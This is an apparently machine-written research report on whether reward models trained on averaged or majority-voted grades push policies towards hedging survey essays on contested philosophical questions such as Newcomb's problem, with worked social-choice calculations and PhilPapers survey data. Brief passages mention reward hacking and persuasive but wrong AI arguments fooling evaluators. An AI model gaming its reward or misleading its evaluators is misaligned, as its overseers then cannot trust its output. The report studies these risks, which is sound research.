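# Do Consensus-Trained Writing Judges Reward Hedging over Committed Philosophical Argument?

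## What a consensus-trained writing judge is, and what counts as hedging

A writing judge is a model that scores texts so that developers can train a second model, called the policy, to write better ones. In this training, known as reinforcement learning, the policy writes essays, the judge scores them, and over many rounds the policy shifts towards whatever scores well. Many writing judges are reward models, which developers train on human readers' ratings or comparisons to give each text a single score. A reward model is consensus-trained when its developers combine several readers' grades, by average or majority vote, and train the model on the result.

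That merging is awkward in philosophy, because competent readers disagree about conclusions and tend to divide into groups. A consequentialist holds that only outcomes make an act right or wrong, while a Kantian holds that some acts are wrong whatever their outcomes. They may read an essay on lying with equal care and still grade it differently. A school, in this report, is a group of graders who share such a position and the standards that go with it. A policy trained to satisfy several schools at once might learn to survey their positions without defending any of them, and one trained to satisfy a single school might learn to flatter it.

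### From grades to a reward

Developers need a judge because no program can check an essay. For mathematics and code, as *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) explains, a programmatic verifier supplies a reliable reward, but for writing, developers have to learn the reward from human judgments or examples of expert work. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that human grading is expensive. Learned reward models are also prone to "reward hacking", in which the model being trained produces texts that score well without being good.

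In the standard procedure, which *Hidden Consensus* (2026) summarises, developers collect comparisons from people, fit a reward model to the pooled judgments and then optimise a policy against the model's score. Some developers collect numerical scores instead, which make the effect of pooling easier to see. Suppose ten philosophers, five consequentialists and five Kantians, grade essays on whether one may lie to save a life. All ten give the first essay 6 out of 10. The consequentialists give another essay 9 and the Kantians give it 3, which also averages 6. Once the developers replace the individual scores with their averages, the training data no longer distinguishes an essay that everyone found decent from one that half the graders admired and the other half thought poor.

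Keeping the individual marks would not preserve the information. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a model fitted to raw scores by least squares still converges on the average if it has no access to whatever made the graders differ. They call this missing information hidden context. In their example, a chatbot serves college applicants who mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on the applicants' pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms those who needed it. In the lying example, the hidden context is the grader's school.

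Comparisons lose the disagreement by another route. A grader reads two essays and picks the better one. The usual model of such choices, named after Bradley, Terry and Luce, assigns each essay a score u and sets the probability that a grader prefers essay a to essay b at

exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))).

Fitting the judge means adjusting the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If the schools split five against five over a pair, the best match for that pair is one half, and one half means equal scores. Ten indifferent graders tossing coins would produce the same thing. Across a whole collection of essays, Siththaranjan and colleagues show, the fitted scores rank the essays by Borda count, which is the average probability that a grader prefers a given essay to the others in the set. Only wins and losses enter that count. A Kantian who finds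 an essay slightly the worse of two and a Kantian who finds it worthless cast the same vote. (The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a judge flexible enough to give any essay any score, so a real reward model will only approximate the result.)

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes the loss in stronger terms, claiming that a reward model fitted to merged preferences cannot distinguish full agreement from an even split. This is true of averaged scores but not of comparisons, where unanimous graders push two scores far apart and evenly divided graders push them together. A judge trained on comparisons instead cannot distinguish graders who are evenly split between strong opposing preferences from graders who have little preference either way.

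Majority voting discards more information, because it records only the winner, so a vote of six to four and a vote of ten to none produce the same label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares a model trained on these hard labels with models trained on soft labels, which keep the split among the graders. With very few graders, there may be no majority. In a corpus that *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines, two experts judged each item and disagreed 50.1% of the time, so a tie-breaking convention settled about half of the labels. Later researchers often cannot undo the merging. HelpSteer2, a public collection of rated chatbot responses, comes with merged scores and no grader identities, and according to *Whose Gold?*, few preference collections keep each grader's label.

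Merging grades is meant to cancel mistakes, and it works when graders' errors are independent. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, concedes that a two-to-one split may only mean that one person misread the post, and it extends its argument to reward models only as a hypothesis. But cancelling mistakes doesn't justify merging the grades of ten philosophers who divide by school and would divide the same way if they graded the essay again next month, because their disagreement carries information about the standards they apply. Merging also gives graders a motive to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues use voting theory to show that people can gain influence over the learned reward by misreporting their preferences. A Kantian who knows that consequentialists sit on the same panel could, for example, overstate a preference for Kantian essays.

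Developers then train the policy against the judge. For each of thousands of essays, the policy receives only the judge's single score, not the spread of the graders' marks. A slight bias in the judge, too small to matter when a person uses it to rank a few essays, can therefore shape everything the policy writes. The same is true of judges that developers do not fit to grades. *Writer-R1* (2026) traces how work on open-ended writing has moved from human comparisons towards language models that assess texts, often with an explicit rubric. A rubric can also reflect a consensus, if its writers keep only the criteria that every school would accept.

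### Hedging, with Newcomb's problem as the example

People use "hedging" to mean at least four things, and a judge could favour one while punishing another.

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, a predictor with an excellent record presents you with two boxes, one transparent and one opaque. You may take both or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds $1,000. Yesterday the predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. Evidential decision theorists, who ask what your choice would be evidence for, take only the opaque box because, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, that choice is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000. Causal decision theorists, who ask what your choice would cause, take both. They argue that the contents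 are already fixed, so taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds.

A committed essay defends a stated thesis and answers objections to it. One on Newcomb's problem might open, "I am not certain of this, but you should take both boxes." The first clause is uncertainty marking, a phrase that lowers the writer's expressed confidence without making the claim less definite. Removing it would leave the thesis, the reasons and the replies to objections unchanged. The phrase may be useful to the reader if the writer really is unsure, or it may be a verbal habit.

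Vagueness does more damage. "What we should do in Newcomb's problem depends in deep ways on how we understand choice and prediction" sounds like a thesis, but no decision theorist in either camp would deny it, and it is hard to imagine an objection that could show it false.

A survey essay can be precise and well argued without reaching a verdict. For example, an essay on Newcomb's problem might say that evidential decision theorists take one box and causal decision theorists take both, then accurately present the best case for each. Leaving out a verdict is fine if someone asked for an overview, but it is a serious fault if they asked whether to take one box or both.

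An essay can also commit to a middle position, such as "Neither theory deserves full trust, so weigh them together: take one box when the transparent box holds $1,000, and both when it holds $900,000." Both schools can attack this claim, and Nozick himself later defended a view of this kind. A hurried reader might still mistake it for evasion because it falls between the two schools. An essay arguing that Newcomb's problem has no right answer because "rational" has two meanings is also committed, since it has a thesis that someone could refute.

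A justified qualification differs from all of these. An example is "You should take both boxes, provided that your choice today has no influence on what the predictor did yesterday." Without the proviso, the essay would claim more than its argument supports, since the causal case rests on the contents being fixed. The proviso also lets an opponent see which assumption to challenge. Deleting the cautious words is a fair rough test for single sentences. If the argument is unchanged, they were uncertainty marking; if it now claims too much, they were a qualification. The test cannot detect a survey essay, which may contain no cautious phrases, so measuring hedging by counting words such as "perhaps" will penalize careful writers while missing essays that have no thesis.

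### Why anyone wants such a judge

Newcomb's problem, like most philosophical questions, has no agreed answer. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual when nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. They want models that help humans with such questions. They collected expert ratings of critiques because they hope readers will disagree less about how good an argument is than about whether its conclusion is true. For example, one objection to utilitarianism, the theory that one should maximise total welfare, is that it struggles with infinite utilities. If the theory's defender has restricted it to finite cases, the objection is nearly irrelevant, and readers can see that without settling whether utilitarianism is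 true. Cooper and colleagues admit that their hope is hard to justify theoretically, but they point to philosophy textbooks, which mostly teach arguments from unsettled debates.

Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here in his own name, gives a broader motive in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He sees philosophy as largely the work of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, and advanced AI systems will face many such cases. His main example is manipulation. A system that can foresee how a person will react to every possible wording has to decide which wordings respect that person's autonomy, and it may be unable to just ask, because the answer would depend on how it phrased the question. He calls the philosophy he wants "human-like" because there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept like this, only ways that humans would endorse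 on reflection. He accepts that different humans might endorse different ones, and compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow to the older question of whose values it should serve. But he doesn't think anyone has to solve ethics before building these systems, since most philosophical mistakes are survivable and an AI that is unsure can often consult people.

Carlsmith suspects that philosophy is harder to evaluate than other work that resists testing. People can practise grading forecasts on short-range predictions that soon come true or fail, but philosophy, and especially ethics, provides no such feedback. He notes that we can observe where opinion converges, but whether the consensus is right is a separate question. This limits a consensus-trained judge, which can at best reproduce what its graders agree on. One of his remedies is to evaluate work at the level of the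 best human readers, assuming that people can recognise good reasoning they could not have produced. He thinks scoring essays would meet only part of the need, since he would rather collect examples of people reasoning through a live case than the theoretical arguments typical of academic papers.

Others doubt that assumption. In a December 2022 forum thread on *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, a post by Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, one reader asked whether the plan would require automating philosophy. The stored copy of the thread doesn't show names, but the person who replied defends the post's optimism in the first person and is almost certainly Leike. He concedes that evaluation is often much harder in philosophy than in technical research and may not always be easier than generation. He finds it easier to imagine a charismatic AI-written manifesto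 that is persuasive and hard to refute than technical claims that are both. He also doubts that preventing the worst outcomes depends on solving many new philosophical problems. The questioner was not reassured, and feared most that training would appear to work while persuasive but wrong arguments fooled the evaluators. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Wei Dai, who has long written on how philosophy makes progress, discusses the related question of whether AI systems' philosophical competence will lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

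### Two rival predictions

Hedging and persuasion would pull a policy's essays in opposite directions. The hedging prediction depends on a disagreement penalty, the points a grader takes off an essay because its conclusion belongs to a rival school. An essay that defends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem loses points with the evidential decision theorists on the panel, and an essay that defends taking one box loses points with the causal ones. A survey essay avoids this penalty because it takes neither side. If the penalty is larger than the deduction for giving no verdict, a policy trained on the panel's merged grade should state fewer and fewer verdicts. If Cooper and colleagues are right that experts can grade arguments separately from conclusions, the penalty is small and the prediction fails.

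The persuasion prediction is that the essays will grow more confident, and better at winning over their intended readers than at surviving scrutiny. It fits best with a school-specific reward, which predicts the grade of one named school, because the policy can gain points simply by reaching that school's conclusions. A merged reward could have the same effect if one school supplies most of the graders. The same could happen with a manifesto that appeals to every school, in which case the disagreement penalty plays no part.

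The predictions therefore differ on how often the trained policy will commit itself, which researchers can count. Fewer stated verdicts would favour the hedging prediction. A rise is harder to interpret, because a policy that had learned to argue well would also commit itself more often. To separate good argument from factional persuasion, researchers need graders from outside the school or a direct check on whether the premises support the conclusion. If the policy has only learned to persuade, its marks from the home school will rise while those outside measures stay flat or fall.

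## When averaged grades and majority votes favour a noncommittal essay

According to the hedging prediction, a survey essay wins when graders dislike a rival conclusion more than they dislike having no conclusion. Whether that happens depends on who sits on the panel and how developers merge the grades. Suppose a committed essay gets a grade of *a* from graders of its own school, who make up a share *p* of the panel, and *b* from everyone else. A survey essay gets *h* from every grader. Assume that *a* is higher than *h*, meaning graders prefer a good defence of their own view to a good essay without a verdict. The grades, shares and scores in the worked examples below are hypothetical.

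### Averaged grades

The committed essay averages *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which equals *a* − (1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*). The survey essay averages *h*. So the survey essay wins exactly when

(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) > *a* − *h*.

The difference *a* − *b* is the disagreement penalty, which only a share 1 − *p* of the graders impose. The right-hand side is what graders from the committed essay's own school would deduct for leaving out the verdict. Since 1 − *p* is less than 1, the survey essay can win only if the penalty is larger than that deduction. This requires *b* to be lower than *h*, so graders from other schools must prefer an essay that takes no side to a good essay for a side they reject.

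If *a* = 9, *b* = 3 and *h* = 6.5, the penalty is 6 points and the deduction for giving no verdict is 2.5. The survey essay then has the higher average grade as long as less than about 58% of the panel belongs to the committed essay's school.

| Share of graders in the essay's school | Grade from other schools | Committed essay's average | Survey essay's average | Averaging favours | Majority vote favours |
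|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 | 5.4 | 6.5 | survey | survey |
| 55% | 3 | 6.3 | 6.5 | survey | committed |
| 60% | 3 | 6.6 | 6.5 | committed | committed |
| 40% | 7 | 7.8 | 6.5 | committed | committed |

If a school with 40% of the graders is the largest on its panel, alongside, say, 30% Kantians and 30% virtue ethicists (who judge acts by the character they express), no committed essay can beat the survey. But if there are only two schools, the other has 60% of the graders, and an essay committed to its view averages 6.6 and beats the survey. With these grades, then, averaging favours hedging on a two-school panel only when the schools are nearly equal in size.

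Adding schools makes hedging more likely to win, because a smaller share of judges agrees with each committed essay. If all schools are the same size, the survey can win only if the disagreement penalty exceeds 5 points with two schools, 3.75 with three and about 2.8 with ten. The penalty must exceed 2.5 however many schools there are.

When graders from other schools give the committed essay a 7, every grader prefers it to the survey, so it wins whatever the mix of schools. This should happen if experts can grade an argument separately from its conclusion, as Cooper and colleagues hope they can.

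Graders may also disagree about hedging itself. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* gives a hypothetical example in which 60% of annotators want direct answers and 40% want nuanced caveats, and concludes that a model trained on averaged preferences will become more direct. That follows if both groups care equally. But if the 60% deduct one point for caveats and the 40% deduct two points for their absence, an essay with caveats loses 0.6 points on average and one without them loses 0.8, so averaging favours caveats.

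### Majority votes

Under majority vote, each grader picks the better of two essays and the developers keep only the winner. With the grades above, the committed essay's own school votes for it (9 against 6.5) and everyone else votes for the survey (6.5 against 3), so the committed essay wins whenever its school has more than half of the votes. If the school has 55%, majority vote picks the committed essay but averaging picks the survey, because only averaging counts how strongly the minority dislikes the committed essay. A policy trained on the majority votes would learn to defend whatever most of the panel already believes instead of hedging.

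Under majority vote, the survey essay can win only if no school has more than half the graders. It therefore never wins on a two-school panel with an odd number of graders, because one school always has a majority. When no school has a majority, majority vote may favour the survey more strongly than averaging does. Suppose the developers tell graders that an essay must reach a verdict, and the survey's grade drops from 6.5 to 5. On the panel of 40%, 30% and 30%, the largest school's essay now wins on averages, 5.4 to 5. But the 60% of graders outside that school give its essay a 3 and the survey a 5, so the survey still wins a majority vote.

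Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent alignment projects reduce comparisons to majority labels before fitting a reward model. In an idealised setting, the fitted judge then ranks texts by how many head-to-head majority contests they win, which is the Copeland voting rule. The survey wins all three of its contests on the three-school panel, so it ranks first.

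These results assume that each panel mirrors the population of graders, but small panels often don't. If 55% of all potential graders belong to one school and developers draw three at random for each pair of essays, that school has the majority on only 57% of the panels. With 101 graders, it would have the majority on about 84%. A judge trained on labels from small panels would therefore favour the larger school only weakly. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly warns that, in creative writing, a majority vote mostly reflects which annotators happened to take part when agreement is near chance.

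### Committed essays in the middle

An essay that defends a compromise still reaches a verdict, so its grade depends on how quickly graders' displeasure grows as a conclusion moves away from their own. For example, answers to Newcomb's problem could be placed on a line from 0 (trust only evidential decision theory) to 1 (trust only causal decision theory). In this example, half the graders are at 0 and half at 1, and each grader's displeasure equals the distance between their position and the essay's, raised to the power *k*.

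If *k* = 2, an essay at the midpoint displeases every grader by 0.5², or 0.25. An essay at either end displeases half the graders by 1 and the others not at all, for an average of 0.5, so the midpoint wins. If *k* = 1, every position on the line ties at an average of 0.5. If *k* = 0.5, the midpoint displeases every grader by about 0.71 while the ends still average 0.5, so the ends win.

Graders with a *k* above 1 penalise small departures from their view lightly and large ones much more heavily. If *k* is below 1, the first small departure lowers the grade most, and a compromise scores nearly as badly as the rival theory. Averaging therefore rewards compromise only if graders are fairly tolerant of it. A panel of graders with a *k* below 1 could push a policy towards one of the extremes, or towards a survey essay, which has no position on the line.

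Purists also give a writer a reason to be vague. Shepsle's *The Strategy of Ambiguity* models an ambiguous political candidate as a lottery over positions, and a vague essay can be modelled the same way. Suppose readers think the essay is equally likely to mean 0 or 1. Each reader's expected displeasure is then 0.5, whatever the value of *k*. If *k* = 2, everyone prefers an essay that openly defends the midpoint. If *k* = 0.5, everyone prefers the vague essay, even though only the essay defending the midpoint is informative.

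The winner of a majority vote doesn't depend on how steeply voters' displeasure grows as options move away from their favourites. This follows from the median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. The theorem applies when the options lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are ordered by their favourite points, and that voter's favourite can't lose a majority vote against any other option. *Duncan Black* (Vlek, 2009) sets out the proof. Any option to the left of the median voter's favourite loses because the median voter and everyone further right prefer the median point, and together they make up a majority. The same reasoning rules out options to the right. With an even number of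 voters, the two middle favourites can tie.

Under the theorem, a moderate essay wins only if the median grader is a moderate. With six evidential decision theorists and five causal ones, the median grader is at 0, so an essay defending pure evidential decision theory wins. With five of each and one grader at the midpoint, an essay at the midpoint beats every alternative by six votes to five. If grades are averaged instead, with 60% of the graders at 0, 40% at 1 and *k* = 2, an essay at 0.4 gets the highest average grade, although an essay at 0 would still win a majority vote.

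Philosophers may not have single-peaked preferences. A causal decision theorist might prefer a rigorous essay for the evidential side to a compromise that looks incoherent. Vlek quotes Black's warning that without single-peaked preferences there may be no option that beats all the others, and that this is "by no means exceptional". Essays also differ in more than their conclusions, since two graders who agree about Newcomb's problem may disagree about whether thought experiments are good evidence. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that Black's result doesn't extend to choices that vary along several dimensions. They give conditions under which the average voter's favourite cannot be beaten if a challenger needs 64% of the vote, so a central position is harder to beat when the rule requires more than a bare majority.

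### Comparisons that nobody merges

Developers can also skip the merging step and fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to each grader's individual choices. This still aggregates the graders' preferences, because an idealised model ranks the essays by Borda count, which is each essay's average win rate against the rest of the pool.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that essays with higher average win rates must have higher scores. At the best fit, each essay's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate, and raising an essay's score always raises its predicted win rate. Halpern and colleagues trace this equality to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats the connection with Borda count as known.

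Several researchers expect Borda count to produce bland models. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours broadly accepted answers over those that attract both strong support and strong opposition. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason some models feel like "the safe average", but it offers this as an explanation of an impression and does not test it experimentally. Borda count also does not always favour the survey essay.

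Consider two schools with 55% and 45% of the graders, and a pool of three essays, with one committed essay for each school and one survey. Every grader ranks the survey below their own school's essay and above the rival's, so it wins exactly half its comparisons, for a Borda count of 0.50. The larger school's essay wins 55% of its comparisons against each of the others, so orthodoxy comes first, as it does under majority vote, although averaging the same graders' marks would favour the survey. On the three-school panel of 40%, 30% and 30%, if graders choose at random between two rival essays, the survey wins easily, with a count of about 0.67 against 0.50 for the largest school's essay.

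An essay's Borda count also depends on which other essays are in the pool. In the two-school example, we can add a second, weaker survey that every grader ranks just below the first. The better survey beats the weaker one every time, so its Borda count rises to 0.67. The larger school's essay beats the weaker survey only 55% of the time, because graders from the rival school prefer even a weak survey to an essay for the opposing side, so its count stays at 0.55. The better survey now comes first, although no grader has changed their ranking of the original essays. If the model that supplies essays for comparison writes many surveys of uneven quality, the better ones will gain in the same way.

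This is a version of Borda count's known sensitivity to near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to texts from crowded parts of the pool. If the two surveys shared the weight of one essay, the good survey's lead would shrink but not disappear. Halpern and colleagues also discuss Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy directly on head-to-head preferences without reducing them to scores. If nothing ties the policy to its starting point, this method converges on the text that beats every other by a majority, when there is one. Here that would be the larger school's essay, with or without the weak survey. On the three-school panel, however, the survey beats every other text, so changing the voting rule does not always prevent hedging.

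### Why comparisons lose strength of feeling

The averaging condition depends on the sizes of the two deductions, *a* − *b* and *a* − *h*, which comparisons do not record. If the rival school raised its grade for the committed essay from 3 to 6, that essay could overtake the survey on average, but every comparison between the two would stay the same because 6 is still below the survey's 6.5.

As Siththaranjan and colleagues explain, Borda count converts each grade into a percentile, the share of the pool that the same grader ranks lower, then averages the percentiles. If a grader's marks roughly follow a bell curve, the conversion compresses differences at the extremes, so intense admiration and intense dislike both count for less than in an ordinary average.

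Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons and averages produce the same ranking if the variation in graders' reactions follows the same pattern for every text (with a mild technical condition). In the example here the pattern differs, because graders are sharply divided over committed essays and unanimous about surveys. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

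These results assume that graders reliably choose the essay they rate higher. Real graders are less consistent, and how often they choose an essay gives some information about how strongly they prefer it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, model each user's choices as random, with a stronger preference making the favoured option more likely to win. In the 55% panel, the larger school prefers its committed essay by 2.5 points and the smaller school prefers the survey by 3.5. If these gaps lead the two schools' graders to pick their favourite 62% and 67% of the time respectively, the survey wins by 51% to 49%, as it also does on average grades. If the rates are 92% and 97%, the committed essay wins by 52% to 48%. The more consistently graders pick their favourite, the more a comparison-trained judge follows majority rule rather than average grades.

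Gölz and colleagues also calculate the worst-case loss in average satisfaction from training a model on comparisons. They measure it by dividing the best achievable average by the trained model's average. For Borda count, the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to how decisive the users are. If each user supplies only one comparison, every possible method has a worst-case ratio at least about half as large. These limits apply to the most unfavourable populations, so they don't predict what a panel of philosophers would do.

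Collecting more information from each grader would help. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person, instead of one, are enough to tell indifferent graders from evenly divided ones, under mild assumptions about how preferences are structured. They add that the time a grader takes to decide may also indicate how strongly the grader feels.

Reward models may not follow the idealised theory closely. The theory predicts that when graders are evenly split over a pair, the two scores will be close together. Using collections of rated chatbot responses, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models separated the scores of contested pairs about as widely as those of pairs on which annotators agreed, even when the models were trained on every annotator's label. If the same happens with essays, a judge might strongly prefer a survey, or one school's essay, where its graders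 were divided.

A real judge also has to score essays it has never seen, so it relies on features that many essays share. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model that adds up weighted features can rank one text above another even when every annotator preferred the second. If surveys beat most committed essays in the training data, for example, the judge may learn to deduct points for a stated verdict. An exceptional committed essay could then lose to a survey even if every school prefers the essay. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

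### Taking points off when graders disagree

Some developers want a judge to penalise texts that divide people. One way is to subtract part of the standard deviation of the grades from their average. Suppose 70% of the panel belongs to the committed essay's school and again gives it a 9, while the rest give it a 3. The essay averages 7.2, above the survey's 6.5. But its grades have a standard deviation of about 2.75, and subtracting half of that leaves about 5.8. The survey keeps its 6.5 because everyone gave it the same grade, so it now wins. With this deduction, the committed essay needs about 79% of the panel on its side to win, up from 58%.

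There can be good reasons for such caution. Siththaranjan and colleagues used pairs of chatbot responses, with annotators judging half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response to the safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. The researchers also trained a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response. When they ranked responses by the 1st percentile of that distribution, the rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%.

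In that experiment, disagreement between the two sets of labels was a useful warning that a helpful answer might be dangerous. For philosophical essays, such disagreement may only show that the question is controversial. Scoring by the 1st percentile would be especially harsh on the committed essay, because if rival schools made up more than 1% of the graders, it would score 3 however much everyone else admired it.

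A concern for fairness can have a similar effect. Halpern and colleagues compare a text worth 2 to everyone with a text worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the first text has higher Nash welfare, which multiplies the values instead of adding them. The corresponding average for the committed essay with 70% support is the geometric mean of its grades, about 6.47. This is slightly below the survey's 6.5, although the committed essay leads by 0.7 points on the ordinary average.

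### Picking the best of many essays

In the examples so far, every committed essay received the same grades. But a policy writes good and bad ones, and developers can generate many essays and keep the one that the judge scores highest. This favours whichever kind of essay varies more in quality. Suppose the merged scores of committed essays average 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, those of surveys average 6.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and both follow a bell curve. A single committed essay will usually score lower than a single survey, but the best of 16 committed essays will score about 8.6 on average, compared with about 7.4 for the best of 16 surveys. Even with only two of each, the better committed essay will score slightly higher on average than the better survey, at 6.85 against 6.78.

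However, low scores from rival graders limit how high a committed essay's average can go. If rival graders never give it more than 3, its average on an evenly divided panel cannot exceed 6.5, even with a perfect 10 from its own school. To average 8.6, it would need at least 7.2 from the rivals. Selection therefore helps committed essays only if the policy sometimes writes one that the other school also rates highly.

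Picking the essays with the highest scores also favours essays that the judge overrated. If half of the variance in scores comes from the judge's errors, the true quality of the selected essays would be about 7.3 for the committed essay and about 6.9 for the survey. The committed essay is still ahead, but by much less than the gap between their scores.

Reinforcement learning has a related effect. Developers usually penalise the policy for moving too far from the original model. Halpern and colleagues give the optimal policy under this penalty, which writes each text with a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(*t* × score), where *t* is larger when the penalty is weaker. When *t* is large, a small gap in scores can have a large effect. If every committed essay scored 6.3 and every survey 6.5, setting *t* to 10 would multiply the ratio of surveys to committed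 essays by about seven.

The result changes if committed essays vary more in quality. With the averages and standard deviations from the best-of-16 example, light training at *t* = 0.25 makes committed essays about 6% less common relative to surveys. At *t* = 1 it makes them about 1.6 times as common, because the best committed essays gain enough weight to offset the lower average. So the same judge could encourage hedging under light training and commitment under heavier training. But the formula assumes that training reaches its ideal end point. A real policy learns from the essays it writes, and if early training makes committed essays rarer, it will have fewer chances to find one that both schools admire.

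## Whether expert graders mark down arguments for conclusions they reject

On a divided panel, a survey essay can beat a good committed essay only if graders take off a lot of points for a conclusion they reject. No published study appears to have measured this disagreement penalty on philosophical essays. The closest evidence comes from ratings of short philosophical arguments, and studies of how teachers and business experts grade add a little. The penalty needed for the survey essay to win depends on how philosophers are divided.

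### How philosophers divide

For the 2020 PhilPapers survey, described in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), Bourget and Chalmers surveyed around 2,000 philosophers on 100 philosophical questions. The shares below come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Respondents could accept several answers, so one column counts everyone who accepted or leaned towards an answer and the next counts only those who chose it alone. Kant's moral theory is a form of deontology.

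The last column gives the disagreement penalty above which the survey essay wins, calculated by applying the condition for averaged grades to the shares in the first column of figures. The hypothetical grades are the same as before, with a committed essay getting 9 out of 10 from its own school and a survey essay getting 6.5 from everyone.

| Answer | Accept or lean towards | Chose only this answer | Penalty needed for a survey to win |
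|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% | 4.0 points |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% | 3.7 points |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% | 3.6 points |
| Newcomb's problem: take both boxes | 39.0% | 38.5% | 4.1 points |
| Newcomb's problem: take one box | 31.2% | 30.7% | 3.6 points |

No school has a majority on either question, so a survey essay could win under averaging or majority vote. With these grades, a penalty of about 4 points for conclusions graders reject would be enough for the survey essay to win under averaging.

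That figure assumes that every grader who doesn't share the essay's view imposes the full penalty, which is unlikely. About 31% of those who answered the Newcomb question gave an answer other than one box or two, and some of them may be undecided. If all of them graded an essay arguing for two boxes as generously as two-boxers do, only the one-boxers would mark it down, and the penalty would have to exceed 8 points. Another 714 of the survey's 1,785 respondents skipped the question or didn't know it well enough to answer, so a panel drawn from philosophers in general would include many graders with no position on it.

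In normative ethics, only 66% of respondents chose exactly one of the three theories, and many accepted more than one. A philosopher who leans towards both deontology and virtue ethics has little reason to mark down a good essay for either.

Other questions do have majority answers. In the same survey, 67% of respondents favoured atheism, 62% favoured moral realism (the view that there are moral facts) and 59% favoured compatibilism (the view that free will is compatible with determinism). A panel with those views would, by majority vote, favour an essay defending the majority position over one surveying the positions. Averaging the scores would usually give the same result, since an essay for atheism would lose to the surveying essay only if the penalty for disagreement exceeded about 7.6 points. Training a policy against a judge trained on many topics could therefore lead it to hedge about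 Newcomb's problem but defend atheism.

### Grading the argument instead of the conclusion

Cooper and colleagues hope that experts can grade arguments separately from conclusions. They expect this to be easier when graders see an argument in the context of the claims it responds to, and sometimes when graders rate specific qualities separately. Their dataset contains 951 rated critiques of 442 short texts, called positions. The positions come from sources including books, blogs, student coursework and language models, and cover topics such as ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Raters did not see where a critique came from, although they could often guess when a model had written it. They took 5 to 15 minutes on average to rate a short position and critique.

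Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Centrality is how much the position depends on the claims under attack, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true. Clarity is how well a careful reader can determine its meaning, and dead weight is how much of it contributes nothing to the argument. "Single issue" is whether the critique concentrates on one point. The overall score starts from strength multiplied by centrality, and raters adjust it for insight, clarity and errors.

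The definition of strength requires raters to set their own views aside. A strength of 0.5 means a reader who had found the attacked claims compelling should become half as confident in them. Raters also have to imagine that they have not thought of any objections, so a critique gets full credit for a point they already knew. A utilitarian could therefore give a high score to an objection to utilitarianism without giving up the theory. Reporting that most philosophers reject a view earns no credit for strength, and a critique that merely expresses disagreement gets a low score.

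One example in the dataset shows how closely raters can agree. The position is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. They are that Aunt Dahlia thinks Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that she is right about everything she believes. It follows that he ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. The three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique is that the second premise is a moral claim in disguise, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave that critique 0.95, 1 and 1. They needed to agree only about which premise made a moral claim, not about whether facts can ever imply moral conclusions.

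### What happened when raters compared their grades

Cooper and colleagues also tested how far raters agreed more generally, using 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23. They gave their first ratings without seeing anyone else's, then discussed and revised them over seven to eight hours in two meetings and some further time in writing. The instructions were to change a rating because of the arguments, never just because others disagreed.

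The researchers measured disagreement with a weighted average of the gaps on each dimension, giving the overall score half the weight for any reasonably clear critique. Before the discussion, each rater's scores differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13. Afterwards, they differed by 0.06 to 0.07. On a ten-point scale, the difference fell from roughly one point to a little over half a point.

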